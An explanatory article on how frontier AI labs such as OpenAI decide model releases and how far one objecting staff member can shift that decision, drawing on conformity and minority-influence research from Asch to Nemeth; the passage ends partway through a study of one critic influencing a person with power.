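# Can a single dissenter change a release decision at a frontier AI lab?

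## How a model's release is decided and what an objection can change

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Before one of these companies releases a new model, its staff test the model for dangerous abilities and report the results to executives and, in some companies, to a board. The release decision that follows is to make the model available, delay it, hold it back, or release it with limits or extra safeguards. A dissenter is a member of the deciding group, or an adviser to it, who objects to what the majority favours.

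A single dissenter can sometimes change a release decision, but rarely by stopping the release outright. Very few people have the formal power to block a release, so most dissenters have to convince someone who does, or give that person more to lose by going ahead. They can realistically win a change in the terms, such as a later date, another round of tests or a smaller group of first users. Even that depends on when they speak and what evidence they bring.

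### The path to release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes one lab's whole release process, from first test to board review. It applies to models that could contribute to "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The company tracks three routes to such harm: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company began rewriting the framework in August 2026. Job titles and who has the final say also differ between labs, but the order of the steps is still a fair guide to how such a decision is made.

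Before testing starts, someone has to decide whether a launch needs the full process. OpenAI applies it to every frontier model it plans to release and to changes that make an earlier assessment out of date, such as letting customers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data). Small updates can skip it, so the earliest objection a dissenter can raise is that an update is too large to skip the process. An internal advisory group decides the unclear cases.

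Next, every covered model goes through automated capability tests with warning scores that OpenAI fixes in advance. Slower studies can follow, with experts trying to misuse the model, laboratory trials or outside evaluators. The people running the tests are best placed to object, and they will do so on technical grounds, such as tasks that were too easy, a model that lacked tools a real attacker would give it, or too little time. The complaint about time reached the press in April 2025. According to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing sparks safety concerns* (2025), eight people, either OpenAI staff or outside testers, said they had "just days" to evaluate new models. They had six months for GPT-4, and some worrying capabilities came to light only after two months. The same objection can carry more weight when a manager makes it. When OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness in December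 2025, the duties included deciding when a model needs more safeguards or a restricted release, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported.

The testers then compile a report of the results and any observations that should affect how readers interpret them. An objection at this point may be a one-sentence caveat that a low score probably understates what the model can do. OpenAI's written policy supports such a caveat. The company treats any one round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because users later find better ways to prompt and equip it.

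A second report covers safeguards. It lists the ways the planned release could lead to severe harm, matches each one to a protection, gives evidence that the protection works, and estimates the residual risk, meaning the danger that remains with the safeguards in place. A security engineer might object that the list leaves out a route to harm. Someone who has spent a week getting past the model's refusals might object that a listed protection fails. Both objections are specific enough for a colleague to check, which makes them harder to dismiss than general unease.

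Both reports go to the internal advisory group, which at OpenAI is the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). An advisory group's recommendations do not bind the person who decides. SAG can recommend release, ask for further evaluation of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose different release conditions or stronger protections. None of these options is an outright refusal, and OpenAI asks the group to keep its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible. In practice, a member who objects is therefore arguing for more evidence or different terms. They may also have to answer the argument that rivals have already released something comparable, since the group includes the baseline risk from other companies' models in its assessment.

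An executive, usually the chief executive or a delegate, then makes the decision and accepts the residual risk on the company's behalf. At this stage, objections come from other senior people, who appeal to the executive directly. The board or one of its committees may review the decision afterwards, and a director can demand reports, press for a reversal and vote. Staff outside this chain have a narrower route. At OpenAI, any employee can report a suspected breach of the framework. The employee is then objecting that the company broke its own rule, and need not prove that the model is dangerous.

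A model also goes through more than one review before release. OpenAI now separates research, use by its own staff and release to outsiders, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next, as the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). During staff use, the model can already reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. An objection about what the model might do by itself, rather than what customers might do with it, therefore needs to come before staff use, because the feared exposure begins then and not at the public launch.

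### What a dissenter can get short of a stop

Most possible outcomes of an objection do not stop the release. Recent events at OpenAI illustrate several of these outcomes, although no public account credits any of them to a lone objector.

- A delay. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had halted reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its newest models intended for release, 日本時事新聞 reported.
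- A request for more data. This sounds like the weakest result and can be among the strongest, because new evidence may move a model into a stricter category. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, the company described gathering more evidence on a model that it had earlier thought might reach its "Critical" level for cyber capability. It concluded that the model did.
- Extra safeguards. The Critical rating brought these with it for Astra.
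- A narrower release. A company can offer a model through its own servers without handing over the underlying files, or open it to a few vetted customers first. In 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to start GPT-5.6 with a short list of trusted partners, according to The Next Web's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*.
- A recorded disagreement. OpenAI promises to document SAG's decision and reasoning, which leaves open whether a member who disagreed appears in the record.
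- A changed rule for next time. The dissenter loses on this model and wins on the one after it.

A written record can help a dissenter reopen a release decision, as well as protect their reputation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to show how the company meets Californian and European rules, requires it to justify in writing why a model's risks are acceptable. The company must include foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. An overruled dissenter who gets their concern listed among those conditions has given the company grounds to reconsider the decision if the concern comes true.

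### Changed, compared with what?

A person changed a release decision if the company would have decided differently had that person kept quiet and everything else stayed the same. Nobody can observe that alternative decision. Suppose an OpenAI employee had argued for a staggered launch of GPT-5.6 in the week that Washington asked for one. If the company then staggered the launch, the objection may have made no difference, because the company might have done so at Washington's request alone. A delay after an objection is weak evidence that the objection caused it, since launches also slip because of bugs or a shortage of computing power.

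Observers can also underestimate a dissenter's influence. A team that expects a tough reviewer may add safeguards before the meeting, so the reviewer has nothing to object to and appears to have had no effect. An objection can also make a delay more likely without causing one. If it raises the chance of a delay from one in five to one in two, it has had a large effect, but half the time the model still ships on schedule and the objection appears to have failed.

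Public cases are also a poor sample because people whose objections fail have more reason to go outside the company. When an objection succeeds, the company adds the safeguard and describes it at launch as part of its ordinary care. The objector has got what they wanted, usually owes the company confidentiality, and has little reason to call a journalist. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) gives an example of each outcome. It briefly notes that an internal committee at DeepMind played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, the company's system for predicting protein structures. It gives far more detail about Axon, a maker of police equipment, where nine of eleven ethics board members publicly resigned after the company announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them.

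A hypothetical example shows how far this can mislead. Suppose 100 people object across many releases and 30 of them get something changed. If one in 30 successes and one in seven failures become public, outsiders hear of one success and ten failures, and they conclude that dissent works about 9 percent of the time instead of 30 percent. Nobody knows the real proportions. There is also some bias in the opposite direction, because labs like to publicise their own caution and people who gave up before speaking aren't counted. Documented cases can show how an objection works or fails, but they can't be used to estimate a success rate.

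### What an objection needs

How far an objection gets depends on four conditions. The most obvious is that somebody has to voice it. A doubt that a tester keeps private never reaches the report, and the executive who reads the report will reasonably take the absence of an objection for agreement.

To change a release decision, an objection must either persuade the other decision-makers or bind them. Psychologists call the persuasive route minority influence, in which a smaller number of people who disagree change the judgement or behaviour of a majority. For example, one member of a nine-person committee might call the tests too weak and persuade four others to ask for more data. Minority influence may depend on whether colleagues think the objector is sincere. Authentic dissent comes from someone who holds the view and is seen by others to hold it. Assigned dissent comes from someone who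 was given the role of arguing the case, such as a devil's advocate. Much of its appeal is that a lab can schedule it for every launch. An objector with a veto doesn't need to change anyone's mind. A veto is the power of one person or body to stop a decision whatever the others want, even if the holder is wrong and unpopular.

The dissenter also has to raise the objection in time and with evidence. If someone reports a flaw in a test while testing is under way, the lab only has to rerun the test. Fixing the same flaw just before launch would delay the release, so the executive will want much better evidence before agreeing to it. How much evidence is enough depends on which side has the burden of proof. If the default is to release on the planned date, the dissenter has to show that the model is dangerous. If the default is to wait until the developers show that the model is safe, the dissenter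 only has to find a flaw in their argument.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. The developer writes it, someone else reviews it, and it then goes to the decision-makers, who treat the system as unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise. In the paper's illustrative sketch, a developer argues that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, and allows a margin for one year of expected improvement in the tools and prompts that people use with it. A dissenter who expects faster improvement can challenge that assumption without disputing any test results, so everyone involved can see exactly where they disagree.

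Critics say that safety cases create false assurance because adequate ones are so hard to write and review. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that the method works, though most practitioners think it does. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but describes full safety cases as an aspiration. OpenAI had already, in some cases, treated a model as having crossed a danger threshold because its staff could not rule that out, even with no direct evidence that it had. Under a rule like that, a well-founded doubt is enough to trigger stronger safeguards.

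Last, ignoring the objection must have consequences for the lab. The formal rules ensure this for a veto holder. Everyone else depends on pressure outside the vote, and Schuett and colleagues list several kinds that can move a company even when a board's decisions have no legal force: the board can publish its view, members can resign or threaten to, employees can leave, and shareholders can apply pressure. They add that the threat of employees leaving carries more weight when the company is short of talent. An evaluator who is hard to replace may therefore have more influence over a launch than their rank suggests.

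## Why people with doubts stay silent

Employees often keep concerns about work from their bosses. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees from consulting, finance, pharmaceuticals and other industries. Of these, 34 recalled at least one issue they considered important but felt unable to raise with their superiors. About a third had kept quiet about problems in how the organisation worked, and one in five about a matter of ethics or fairness. An evaluator at an AI lab who thinks a test was too weak must also decide whether to speak up, which is harder if everyone else in the meeting seems satisfied with the test.

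### One person against a unanimous group

In *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (1956), the psychologist Solomon Asch tested what people do when everyone around them denies something they can plainly see. He put one unsuspecting student at a time in a classroom with a group of his accomplices, and everyone called out in turn which of three lines matched a fourth in length. On 12 of the 18 rounds, the accomplices all named the same wrong line. The real subject sat next to last and so heard nearly all of their answers before giving his own. The lines were easy to tell apart, as 37 other students who wrote down their answers without knowing anyone else's got fewer than 1 percent wrong.

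The 123 real subjects gave a wrong answer 36.8 percent of the time on those 12 rounds, but individuals varied widely. About a quarter never went along with the group, and slightly more than a quarter did so on at least eight rounds.

Asch (1955, *Scientific American*) also varied the size of the majority. A single opponent had almost no effect. The error rate was 13.6 percent of rounds with two opponents and 31.8 percent with three, but larger majorities, up to 15 people, added little. A small committee therefore gives a doubter no obvious protection, since three colleagues who agree exert most of the pressure that a much larger group would.

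The effect has held up. *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) repeated the experiment at the University of Bern with five accomplices per group and 202 usable subjects. The 99 subjects who were not paid for accuracy gave wrong answers 33 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for the 103 who earned one Swiss franc for each correct answer. The researchers also asked yes-or-no questions about politics. When the accomplices said that trade unions should have more power, 72 percent of subjects said so too, but only 29 percent did when the accomplices said no. Across five such questions, the average gap was 38 percentage points. No subjects answered alone, so the gap combines the effects of opposite pressures, and the effect of either one was presumably smaller.

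### What one ally changes

Asch then gave the subject a partner who answered correctly. Errors fell from roughly one answer in three under a unanimous majority to one in twelve. The subjects felt warmly towards the partner but denied that the partner had made them independent.

A dissenting partner reduced the subjects' errors even when the partner was wrong. In one version, the partner always picked a line further from the truth than the majority's choice, and the subjects' errors still dropped to 9 percent. A partner who was wrong but closer to the truth than the majority helped less, cutting the majority's effect by about a third. A colleague who opposes a launch for a bad reason may still make it easier for the next person to raise a sound objection.

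Subjects lost most of the benefit of having an ally when the ally joined the majority. With a truthful partner for the first six rounds, 18 of 27 subjects stayed completely independent. After the partner switched, the subjects began to yield about as often as people who had never had any support. Errors rose less when the partner instead left the room, supposedly for an appointment with the dean. Before a difficult meeting, a doubter therefore has reason to ask whether a sympathetic colleague agrees and will hold the position under questioning.

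Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, run in 1961 and 1962, show a similar pattern when the pressure comes from an authority. An experimenter told volunteers to give a man what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combines the results of 21 versions of the experiment. In the standard version, 25 of 40 volunteers continued to the maximum of 450 volts. When two apparent fellow volunteers refused to go on, only 4 of 40 did. Peers who urged the volunteer to obey had a much smaller effect: 29 of 40 reached the maximum.

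This is evidence about the effect of two people openly refusing, which is more support than one sympathetic colleague provides. Each version had only 20 or 40 participants, and archival researchers have found troubling differences between Milgram's public account and what happened in the laboratory. Still, the drop from 25 to 4 is too large to attribute to chance. In another version, which may be closer to a model tester's position, the volunteer read out the word pairs while someone else gave the shocks, and 37 of 40 stayed to the end. People who supply test results for a release that someone else approves may likewise feel that objecting is not their job.

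### Self-doubt, fear and false agreement

When everyone else seems to agree, a person with doubts may start to question their own judgement. Or they may trust their judgement but fear the consequences of speaking up. They may also wrongly believe that the others privately agree, a mistake psychologists call pluralistic ignorance.

Asch interviewed his subjects after the experiment and found both self-doubt and fear. Some who yielded quickly had decided that they were wrong and the group was right. Others suspected that the majority were just following the first speaker, but went along anyway. A few took the disagreement as a sign of some defect in themselves that they had to hide.

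Later researchers tried to separate the two motives by letting some subjects hear the group and then answer in private. Subjects who still follow the group must have a reason besides fear of being seen to disagree. *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity* points out weaknesses in this method. It usually compares different people rather than the same person in public and in private, and being the only one to answer privately may itself change how a person behaves.

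Self-doubt probably matters more when the question is hard. Franzen and Mader describe a 1996 experiment by Robert Baron and colleagues in which 90 people identified figures they had seen, with two accomplices giving wrong answers. A chance of winning $20 for accuracy roughly halved conformity on easy tasks, to 15 percent, but increased it on difficult ones. The sample was small, and other studies of payment have had conflicting results. Still, people who badly want to be right may rely more on their colleagues' judgment when they are unsure, and it is rarely easy to tell whether a new model is safe enough.

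Employees who stay silent often fear harming their relationships at work. Among the 40 employees whom Milliken and colleagues interviewed, 30 percent mentioned the risk of a label such as "troublemaker" and 27.5 percent the risk of damaging relationships they depended on. Fewer, 22.5 percent, mentioned retaliation such as losing a job or a promotion. A rule against retaliation does little about the other two worries. A quarter of the interviewees gave a different reason, that speaking up would change nothing. These percentages are rough, because each represents at most 12 people, all recruited through part-time business courses.

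People who keep quiet don't always feel afraid. *Implicit Voice Theories* (Detert and Edmondson, 2011) reports four studies of what employees assume about when speaking up is risky or inappropriate. In HR Magazine's *The importance of psychological safety*, Edmondson explains that the interviews covered more than 230 people at a large multinational technology company and asked about occasions when they had and hadn't spoken to someone more senior. Employees held back ideas for improvement as well as bad news. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes the researchers' observation that reluctance is sometimes felt as "a sense of inappropriateness" instead of intense fear. If a manager asks whether anyone is afraid to speak, people who are withholding something may therefore honestly answer "no".

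Pluralistic ignorance also occurs on company boards. James Westphal and Michael Bednar surveyed outside directors of more than 200 midsized public corporations, according to a summary in the Stanford Social Innovation Review. When a company was performing badly, directors tended to keep their doubts about its strategy to themselves if nobody else had voiced any. Each director's silence then looked like support to the rest. The Christian Science Monitor's *The trouble with silence at work* describes a more trivial case at a Fortune 500 technology company. Staff complained bitterly among themselves about preparing for a weekly project meeting. The manager in charge of the meeting privately called it the "Painfully Meaningless Meeting", but kept holding it to show support for the staff.

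Not all shared silence rests on this mistake. Of the 34 people in the 2003 interviews who had held something back, 26 said that colleagues knew about the same problem and were also uncomfortable raising it. Morrison and Milliken argue in *Sounds of Silence* that top managers may mistake such silence for consensus, while employees come to exaggerate the danger of speaking. For example, if someone disagrees in public and later misses a promotion, colleagues may gossip that the two events are connected, even if they aren't. Morrison and Milliken based this theory on earlier research and did not test it directly. A survey report, *Speaking Truth to Power* (2019), fits part of the theory, since the more senior its respondents were, the more they believed that they listened to others.

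### Would experts behave like Asch's students?

Asch's subjects risked little more than some discomfort in a session of about 20 minutes, while a member of a release committee has more to lose. The subjects also had to give an answer, so going along with the group meant saying something false aloud. A committee member can go along by saying nothing, which is easier. Both differences suggest that people with doubts are more likely to go along at work than in the experiments.

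An expert at a lab also has advantages that Asch's subjects lacked. Asch's accomplices gave no reasons, and the experimenter discouraged discussion, whereas a security engineer can show colleagues the log of a successful attack and let them check it. But discussion can also create pressure to conform. Mallinson and Hatemi (2018), in *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change*, had people discuss a local political issue face to face for 30 to 45 minutes. Afterwards 38 percent had changed their opinion, against 8 percent of those who only read information contradicting their view. The study had only 58 participants, so the estimate is imprecise, and some people may have changed their opinion because they heard a good argument rather than because of social pressure.

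Knowing the other people in the room doesn't seem to make dissent easier. At one of Asch's three colleges, subjects often faced acquaintances or friends. Their error rate was 33.4 percent, not significantly different from the 43.0 and 39.3 percent at the other two. A 2019 Bosnian experiment listed in *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* found that subjects conformed more when the majority belonged to their own group. Many people at frontier labs share a profession and a mission, so they may feel a similar pressure to conform.

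Intelligence and education don't clearly protect people from conforming or staying silent. Franzen and Mader found no significant link between conformity and scores for intelligence or self-esteem. *Debunking Four Myths about Employee Silence*, by James Detert, Ethan Burris and David Harrison, summarises their survey of 439 full-time employees, in which withholding information did not vary with education or income. Expertise in the question under discussion might well help, but neither study measured it.

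Senior people can also stay silent about their doubts, even when they have a great deal at stake. *Set up for a Fall* draws on surveys of American chief executives, other top managers and directors between 2001 and 2007. Companies were less likely to change strategy after poor results when colleagues flattered the chief executive more and echoed the chief executive's opinions more. This is an association, and a struggling chief executive may also attract flattery.

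The benefit of having an ally is the finding most likely to apply to AI evaluators, because it appeared in both a trivial task and a distressing one. Neither 33 nor 37 percent is an estimate of the share of AI evaluators who would suppress a doubt.

### Remedies and what they cost

Asking the leader to speak last has only indirect support. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* describes one laboratory experiment and two surveys in which feeling powerless played a key role in silence. In Milgram's laboratory, 9 of 40 volunteers went to the maximum shock when the experimenter left the room and told them to carry on alone, compared with 25 when he stayed. None of these studies changed when a leader spoke. In Asch's experiments the pressure came from a majority of equals, and having the leader speak last does not stop colleagues from creating that pressure by speaking early and agreeing.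 The rule can also waste time if the executive knows of a legal or commercial constraint that rules out half the options. A published launch date may reveal the leader's preference before the meeting starts.

There is better evidence for having members write down their judgement before discussion. Asch's 37 students who wrote their answers alone were almost always right, which shows how much accurate judgement the group distorted. But these students never had to defend their answers, so the result doesn't show that people stick to what they wrote when others at a meeting disagree. Some people may also keep defending a first impression after better evidence arrives, and signed answers expose a lone objector.

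Announcing the count straight away creates another problem, because everyone learns which side is winning. In *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist who studies dissent, told Schlitz that the majority on a jury's first ballot predicts the final verdict almost 90 percent of the time. Strong evidence could produce both the early majority and the verdict, so the ballot may not be what causes the verdict. A chair can still reduce the risk of the count swaying people by reading out the reasons before the numbers.

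Morrison and Milliken recommend formal channels for speaking up anonymously, which reduce the fear of being labeled negatively. A poll that reports how many people have doubts also corrects pluralistic ignorance, but people have to answer it before they see each other's answers. In a 1955 experiment by Richard Crutchfield, which Franzen and Mader review, 58 percent of people under group pressure agreed that society could suspend free speech when it felt threatened, compared with 19 percent of those who answered alone. The answers were anonymous, so anonymity had not stopped the group from influencing people.

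Anonymity is also hard to keep in a small group. If a committee has one biologist, everyone can guess who questioned the biology tests. And anonymity doesn't help employees who stay silent because they expect no response, unless the company visibly acts on the concerns it collects.

An anonymous doubt probably persuades less than a signed one, although none of these experiments compared the two. Nemeth attributes the power of dissent more to someone believing something different than to the information they offer. An unsigned note gives colleagues little evidence of that belief, because its writer can't answer a rebuttal without giving up anonymity, and nobody sees them hold their position under pressure. Anonymity should weaken a factual point least, such as a tool missing from a test, because colleagues can check it without knowing who raised it. It should do more to weaken a judgement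 about how much risk is acceptable.

A committee can make doubts easier to voice by collecting them anonymously before it meets, reporting how many members share each one, and then asking whether anyone will argue for any of them. A member who learns that two others have the same concern can speak without expecting to be alone.

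## How one consistent dissenter changes other people's judgement

Colleagues can hear an objection and go ahead anyway, so a dissenter also has to change what other people think or do. Asch had studied how a majority changes one person's answer. In the late 1960s the psychologist Serge Moscovici reversed the experiment to find out how a few people with no authority could change the majority's answers. He thought their behaviour mattered most, particularly whether they held the same position every time.

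### Two people who called blue slides green

Moscovici published the best-known test of this idea with Lage and Naffrechoux in 1969. Groups of six people looked at slides and named the colour aloud. The slides were all blue and varied only in brightness. Two of the six people were confederates who secretly worked for the experimenters. The whole group took a colour vision test first, so the four real participants could not blame a strange answer on poor eyesight. According to Coggle's *Moscovici et al 1969*, a set of study notes, 32 groups each made 36 judgements, viewing six slides six times each.

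In these groups both confederates said "green" every time. In 11 other groups they were inconsistent, saying "green" 24 times and "blue" 12 times in random order. Control groups had no confederates, and their members answered privately. Moscovici and Lage ran a similar experiment in 1976 and added groups of four confederates and two real participants. *Minority Influence* (Butera, Falomir-Pichastor and colleagues, 2016) gives the share of "green" answers from real participants in both experiments.

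| Confederates in a group of six | 1969 | 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25% | 1.22% |
| Two, inconsistent | 1.25% | 0.75% |
| Two, consistent | 8.42% | 10.07% |
| Four, inconsistent | not tested | 12.07% |
| Four, consistent | not tested | 40.16% |

A consistent minority of two had a real but small effect, and a consistent majority had about four times that effect. About a third of the participants in the 1969 experiment yielded to the minority, so the 8 percent was spread over quite a few people.

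When the confederates were inconsistent, they still said "green" two thirds of the time, but the result was statistically no different from having no confederates at all. Moscovici et al. concluded that a minority's view wins acceptance through a consistent style. The comparison isn't entirely clean, because the inconsistent pair also said "green" 12 fewer times and openly admitted to seeing blue. A model evaluator who calls the same test inadequate on Monday and acceptable on Thursday, with nothing new in between, is closer to the inconsistent pair than one who drops an objection for a sensible reason, such as the results of a better test.

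The experimenters then gave some participants a second task, supposedly for a different researcher. Each person sat behind a cardboard screen and wrote down whether each of 16 disks, ranging from clearly blue to clearly green, was blue or green. People who had sat with the consistent pair started calling the disks green at a bluer point on the range than the control group did, but people who had sat with the inconsistent pair did not. The consistent pair had apparently changed people's private judgements of colour, including those of some people who had never said "green" aloud.

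### One dissenter against two

This experiment used a minority of two, so it does not show what one person can do. Each confederate had an ally, and having an ally made a large difference to Asch's subjects. A judgement that two people share is also harder to dismiss as a quirk.

*The Social Impact of Majorities and Minorities* (Latane and Wolf, 1981) reviews several arguments that a lone dissenter has an advantage over several dissenters. A lone dissenter has no partner to contradict and attracts all of the group's attention. Colleagues may also assume that anyone willing to face rejection alone must be very sure.

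In 1977, Nemeth, Wachtler and Endicott put six real participants with one, two, three or four confederates who called blue slides "blue-green". Participants with even one confederate gave significantly more "blue-green" answers than the control group. Three confederates had significantly more influence than one or two, but the influence of four did not differ significantly from that of one, two or three.

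Latane and Wolf reanalysed these results with a formula for how influence depends on the number of people, *I* = *sN^t*. *I* is the total influence, *N* is the number of people pressing a view, *s* is the effect one person has in that situation, and *t* is a number below one, so each extra person adds less than the one before. With *t* set to 0.5, the formula fitted the slide results slightly better than a straight line did. Influence then grows with the square root of the number of people, so compared with one dissenter, two have about 1.4 times the influence and four have twice the influence.

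Latane and Wolf also describe an experiment in which people read one-word descriptions of a stranger from up to 24 of the stranger's acquaintances, then rated how much they would like the stranger, from −100 to +100. The first description moved the rating by about 22 points on average, and the effect of further descriptions again grew roughly with the square root of their number. However, the participants did not have to argue with anyone.

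These results suggest that a lone dissenter has about 70 percent of the influence of two, but the estimate is shaky. Everyone in the 1977 experiment answered aloud, so once a participant said "blue-green", the number of dissenters was no longer the one the experimenters had set out to test. "Blue-green" is also easier to accept than "green" when the slide is blue. A later review by Bond (2005), which Butera and colleagues cite, found that curves of this kind mostly fit the evidence no better than straight lines. The safer conclusion is that one dissenter can have a measurable effect and that a second adds to it.

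### Private belief or wider thinking

Moscovici explained the slide results with his conversion theory. When a majority disagrees with people, they worry about being different, compare their answer with everyone else's, and often agree in public without reconsidering the question. When a minority disagrees with them, they feel little pressure to agree and usually don't want to be associated with the minority. But if the minority refuses to give way, they start to wonder whether it might be right. They look at the evidence again, and some of them change their minds in private while still giving their original answer in public.

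A 1985 experiment by Personnaz and Guillon, which used a single dissenter, fits this account. In some groups, one confederate argued against abortion with three participants who supported it. In others, three confederates argued against it with one such participant. The participants later watched a recording and reported what they had been thinking. As the discussion went on, the negative thoughts of participants facing one opponent were increasingly about the arguments and less about their relationship with the opponent. Participants facing three opponents showed the opposite pattern.

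The evidence that seems to support conversion theory most directly has not held up. Someone who stares at a blue slide and then at a white screen sees a yellow-orange afterimage, while a green slide leaves a reddish-purple one. Moscovici and Personnaz (1980) reasoned that people can't easily fake an afterimage. They had one confederate call a blue slide green, and told some participants that 18.2 percent of earlier viewers had agreed with the confederate and others that 81.8 percent had. Almost nobody in either group publicly said "green". But the reported afterimages shifted towards reddish-purple when participants thought the confederate was in the minority, as though they had begun to see green.

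Two other teams published repeats of the experiment in the same journal that year. One found the shift with majorities as well as minorities, and the other found it only among participants who were suspicious of the experiment. Robin Martin later noticed that the original slide let through a lot of green light, so anyone who looked harder would have seen more green in it. When he used a pure blue slide, the afterimages moved the other way, whether the confederate spoke for a majority or a minority. The most likely explanation is that a strange answer makes people look more carefully without converting them to the dissenter's view. That closer attention would still be useful to a dissenter.

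Wendy Wood and four colleagues published a meta-analysis of minority influence studies in 1994. According to Butera and colleagues, the meta-analysis showed that minorities generally had more effect on private and indirect measures than on what people said publicly about the issue itself. This supports what Moscovici's theory says about minorities, but not its claim that majorities change only public behaviour, because majorities changed private opinions too. The contrast between indirect and direct effects was also stronger when the minority was a recognisable social group, usually one that society regards as deviant, than when it was just a small number of people. One engineer who disagrees with eight others is a minority only in number.

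Private influence does not yet affect a release decision if a colleague comes to share the doubt but still votes to launch. It may matter later, since a 2003 study by Tafani and colleagues on attitudes to drugs still found a minority's private influence after ten days. A dissenter who expects slow change has reason to object well before the deciding meeting, and to ask for a written or private poll before the public vote.

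Charlan Nemeth, who worked with Moscovici before developing her own theory, thinks the main benefit of dissent is that it makes people look at a problem from more sides. In her account, disagreeing with a majority is stressful, and stress narrows people's attention to the majority's answer. Disagreeing with a minority is less stressful, so people consider more options. A dissenter who is wrong can therefore still improve a decision, because the others may find a good answer that neither they nor the dissenter had thought of.

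Nemeth and Wachtler tested this in 1983 with a puzzle in which people had to find a standard shape hidden inside more complicated figures. Three of six figures contained it, and one of those was easy to spot. Each group of six people included two or four confederates, who all named the easy figure and the same difficult one, which was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Participants copied both answers more often when there were four confederates than when there were two. Those in groups with two confederates found more correct figures that nobody had mentioned, even when the confederates were wrong about the difficult one. They did not name more wrong figures, so they weren't just guessing more.

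Suppose a tester insists that a model's safeguards fail when users write in French. According to Moscovici's theory, some colleagues will gradually come to believe the tester. According to Nemeth's, a colleague who checks the claim may find that the safeguards work in French but fail when the user uploads a file. The tester would be wrong about French, but the colleague would have found a problem that the company needs to fix before launch.

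Nemeth's experiment used two confederates and measured what individuals wrote down. A committee also has to turn extra ideas into one decision, and may spend its time on a false alarm.

### Facts that only one person knows

Groups can make bad decisions even when their members together know everything they need. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, studied this with what researchers now call a hidden profile, in which each member knows some facts that everyone knows and some that nobody else knows. The best option looks poor to each member, and the group can recognise it only by combining the members' facts.

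Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, built such a problem around an airline that needs a pilot. Three people choose among four candidates, each with ten good or bad qualities. For each of candidates A, B and D, all three people know the same four good qualities, but each person knows a different two of the six faults. For candidate C, all three know the same three faults and one good quality, and each knows a different two of the other six good qualities.

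| Candidate | What each member knows | What the group knows together |
|---|---|---|
| A, B or D | 4 good, 2 bad | 4 good, 6 bad |
| C | 3 good, 3 bad | 7 good, 3 bad |

Almost everyone therefore starts out preferring A, B or D, although C is clearly best. A release committee could easily be in the same position. Suppose three reviewers know the same four reasons to launch, and each also knows of two problems that the others don't. Each reviewer favours launching because they know of more reasons than problems. Together they know of six problems, so launching would be a mistake, but they would choose it unanimously if they voted at the start.

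Discussion doesn't reliably bring out facts that only one member of a group knows. When Stasser and Titus gave every member all the facts, 83 percent of groups chose the best option, but only 18 percent did when some of the facts supporting it were split among the members. People tend to bring up facts that several of them know, and facts that support what they already prefer.

To see whether disagreement helps, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues asked students which pilot they preferred, and then put them into groups of three according to their answers. The results from 135 groups were:

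- When all three members had every fact, all 19 groups chose C.
- When the profile was hidden and all three preferred the same wrong candidate, 2 of 28 groups (7 percent) chose C.
- When they disagreed but all preferred wrong candidates, 12 of 46 (26 percent) chose C.
- When they disagreed and one of them preferred C, 26 of 42 (62 percent) chose C.

Having one person disagree with the other two was as useful as having all three disagree with each other. Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 for groups that agreed, and brought up 71 percent of the available facts instead of 54 percent. In one of the groups that agreed, the members found that they all preferred the same candidate and stopped without discussing any facts.

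The evidence that dissenters help a group when they are right is much stronger than the evidence that they help when they are wrong. The rise from 7 to 26 percent was barely statistically significant, and earlier results were less encouraging. In the 1985 experiment, groups designed to split between two wrong options did no better than groups designed to agree. In a 2002 experiment by Brodbeck and colleagues, groups in which one member disagreed with the other two solved only 5 percent of the problems. A dissenter who is unsure of their conclusion can still improve the group's chances by asking each member what they know that the others may not.

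The students also had unusually favourable conditions. The experimenters told them that one candidate was clearly best and that each member had unique information, and they required a unanimous choice. In the example above, nobody tells the three reviewers that each of them is missing four problems.

### One critic and a person with power

Most of these experiments involved people of equal rank, while at a lab the person who accepts the risk usually outranks the person who objects. Oc, Bashshur and Moore (2019), in *Head above the parapet*, tested whether a single subordinate could affect someone with power over them. In each round, the participant divided 100 points, keeping any number and leaving the rest for three subordinates to share equally. The subordinates, who were actually a computer program, then rated the division from 1 (very unfair) to 5 (very fair). In the groups with one critic,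 two subordinates always gave ratings between 3 and 5, and the critic gave low ratings whenever the participant kept more than an equal share.

In the first study, 70 people in London played for up to £10 on top of their fee. Participants with one critic tended to keep less after a bad rating and more after a good one. The researchers analysed the critic's ratings separately from the other two subordinates' ratings and found that only the critic's affected how much participants kept. The two later studies, with 128 business students and 117 American Democrats, had the same result.

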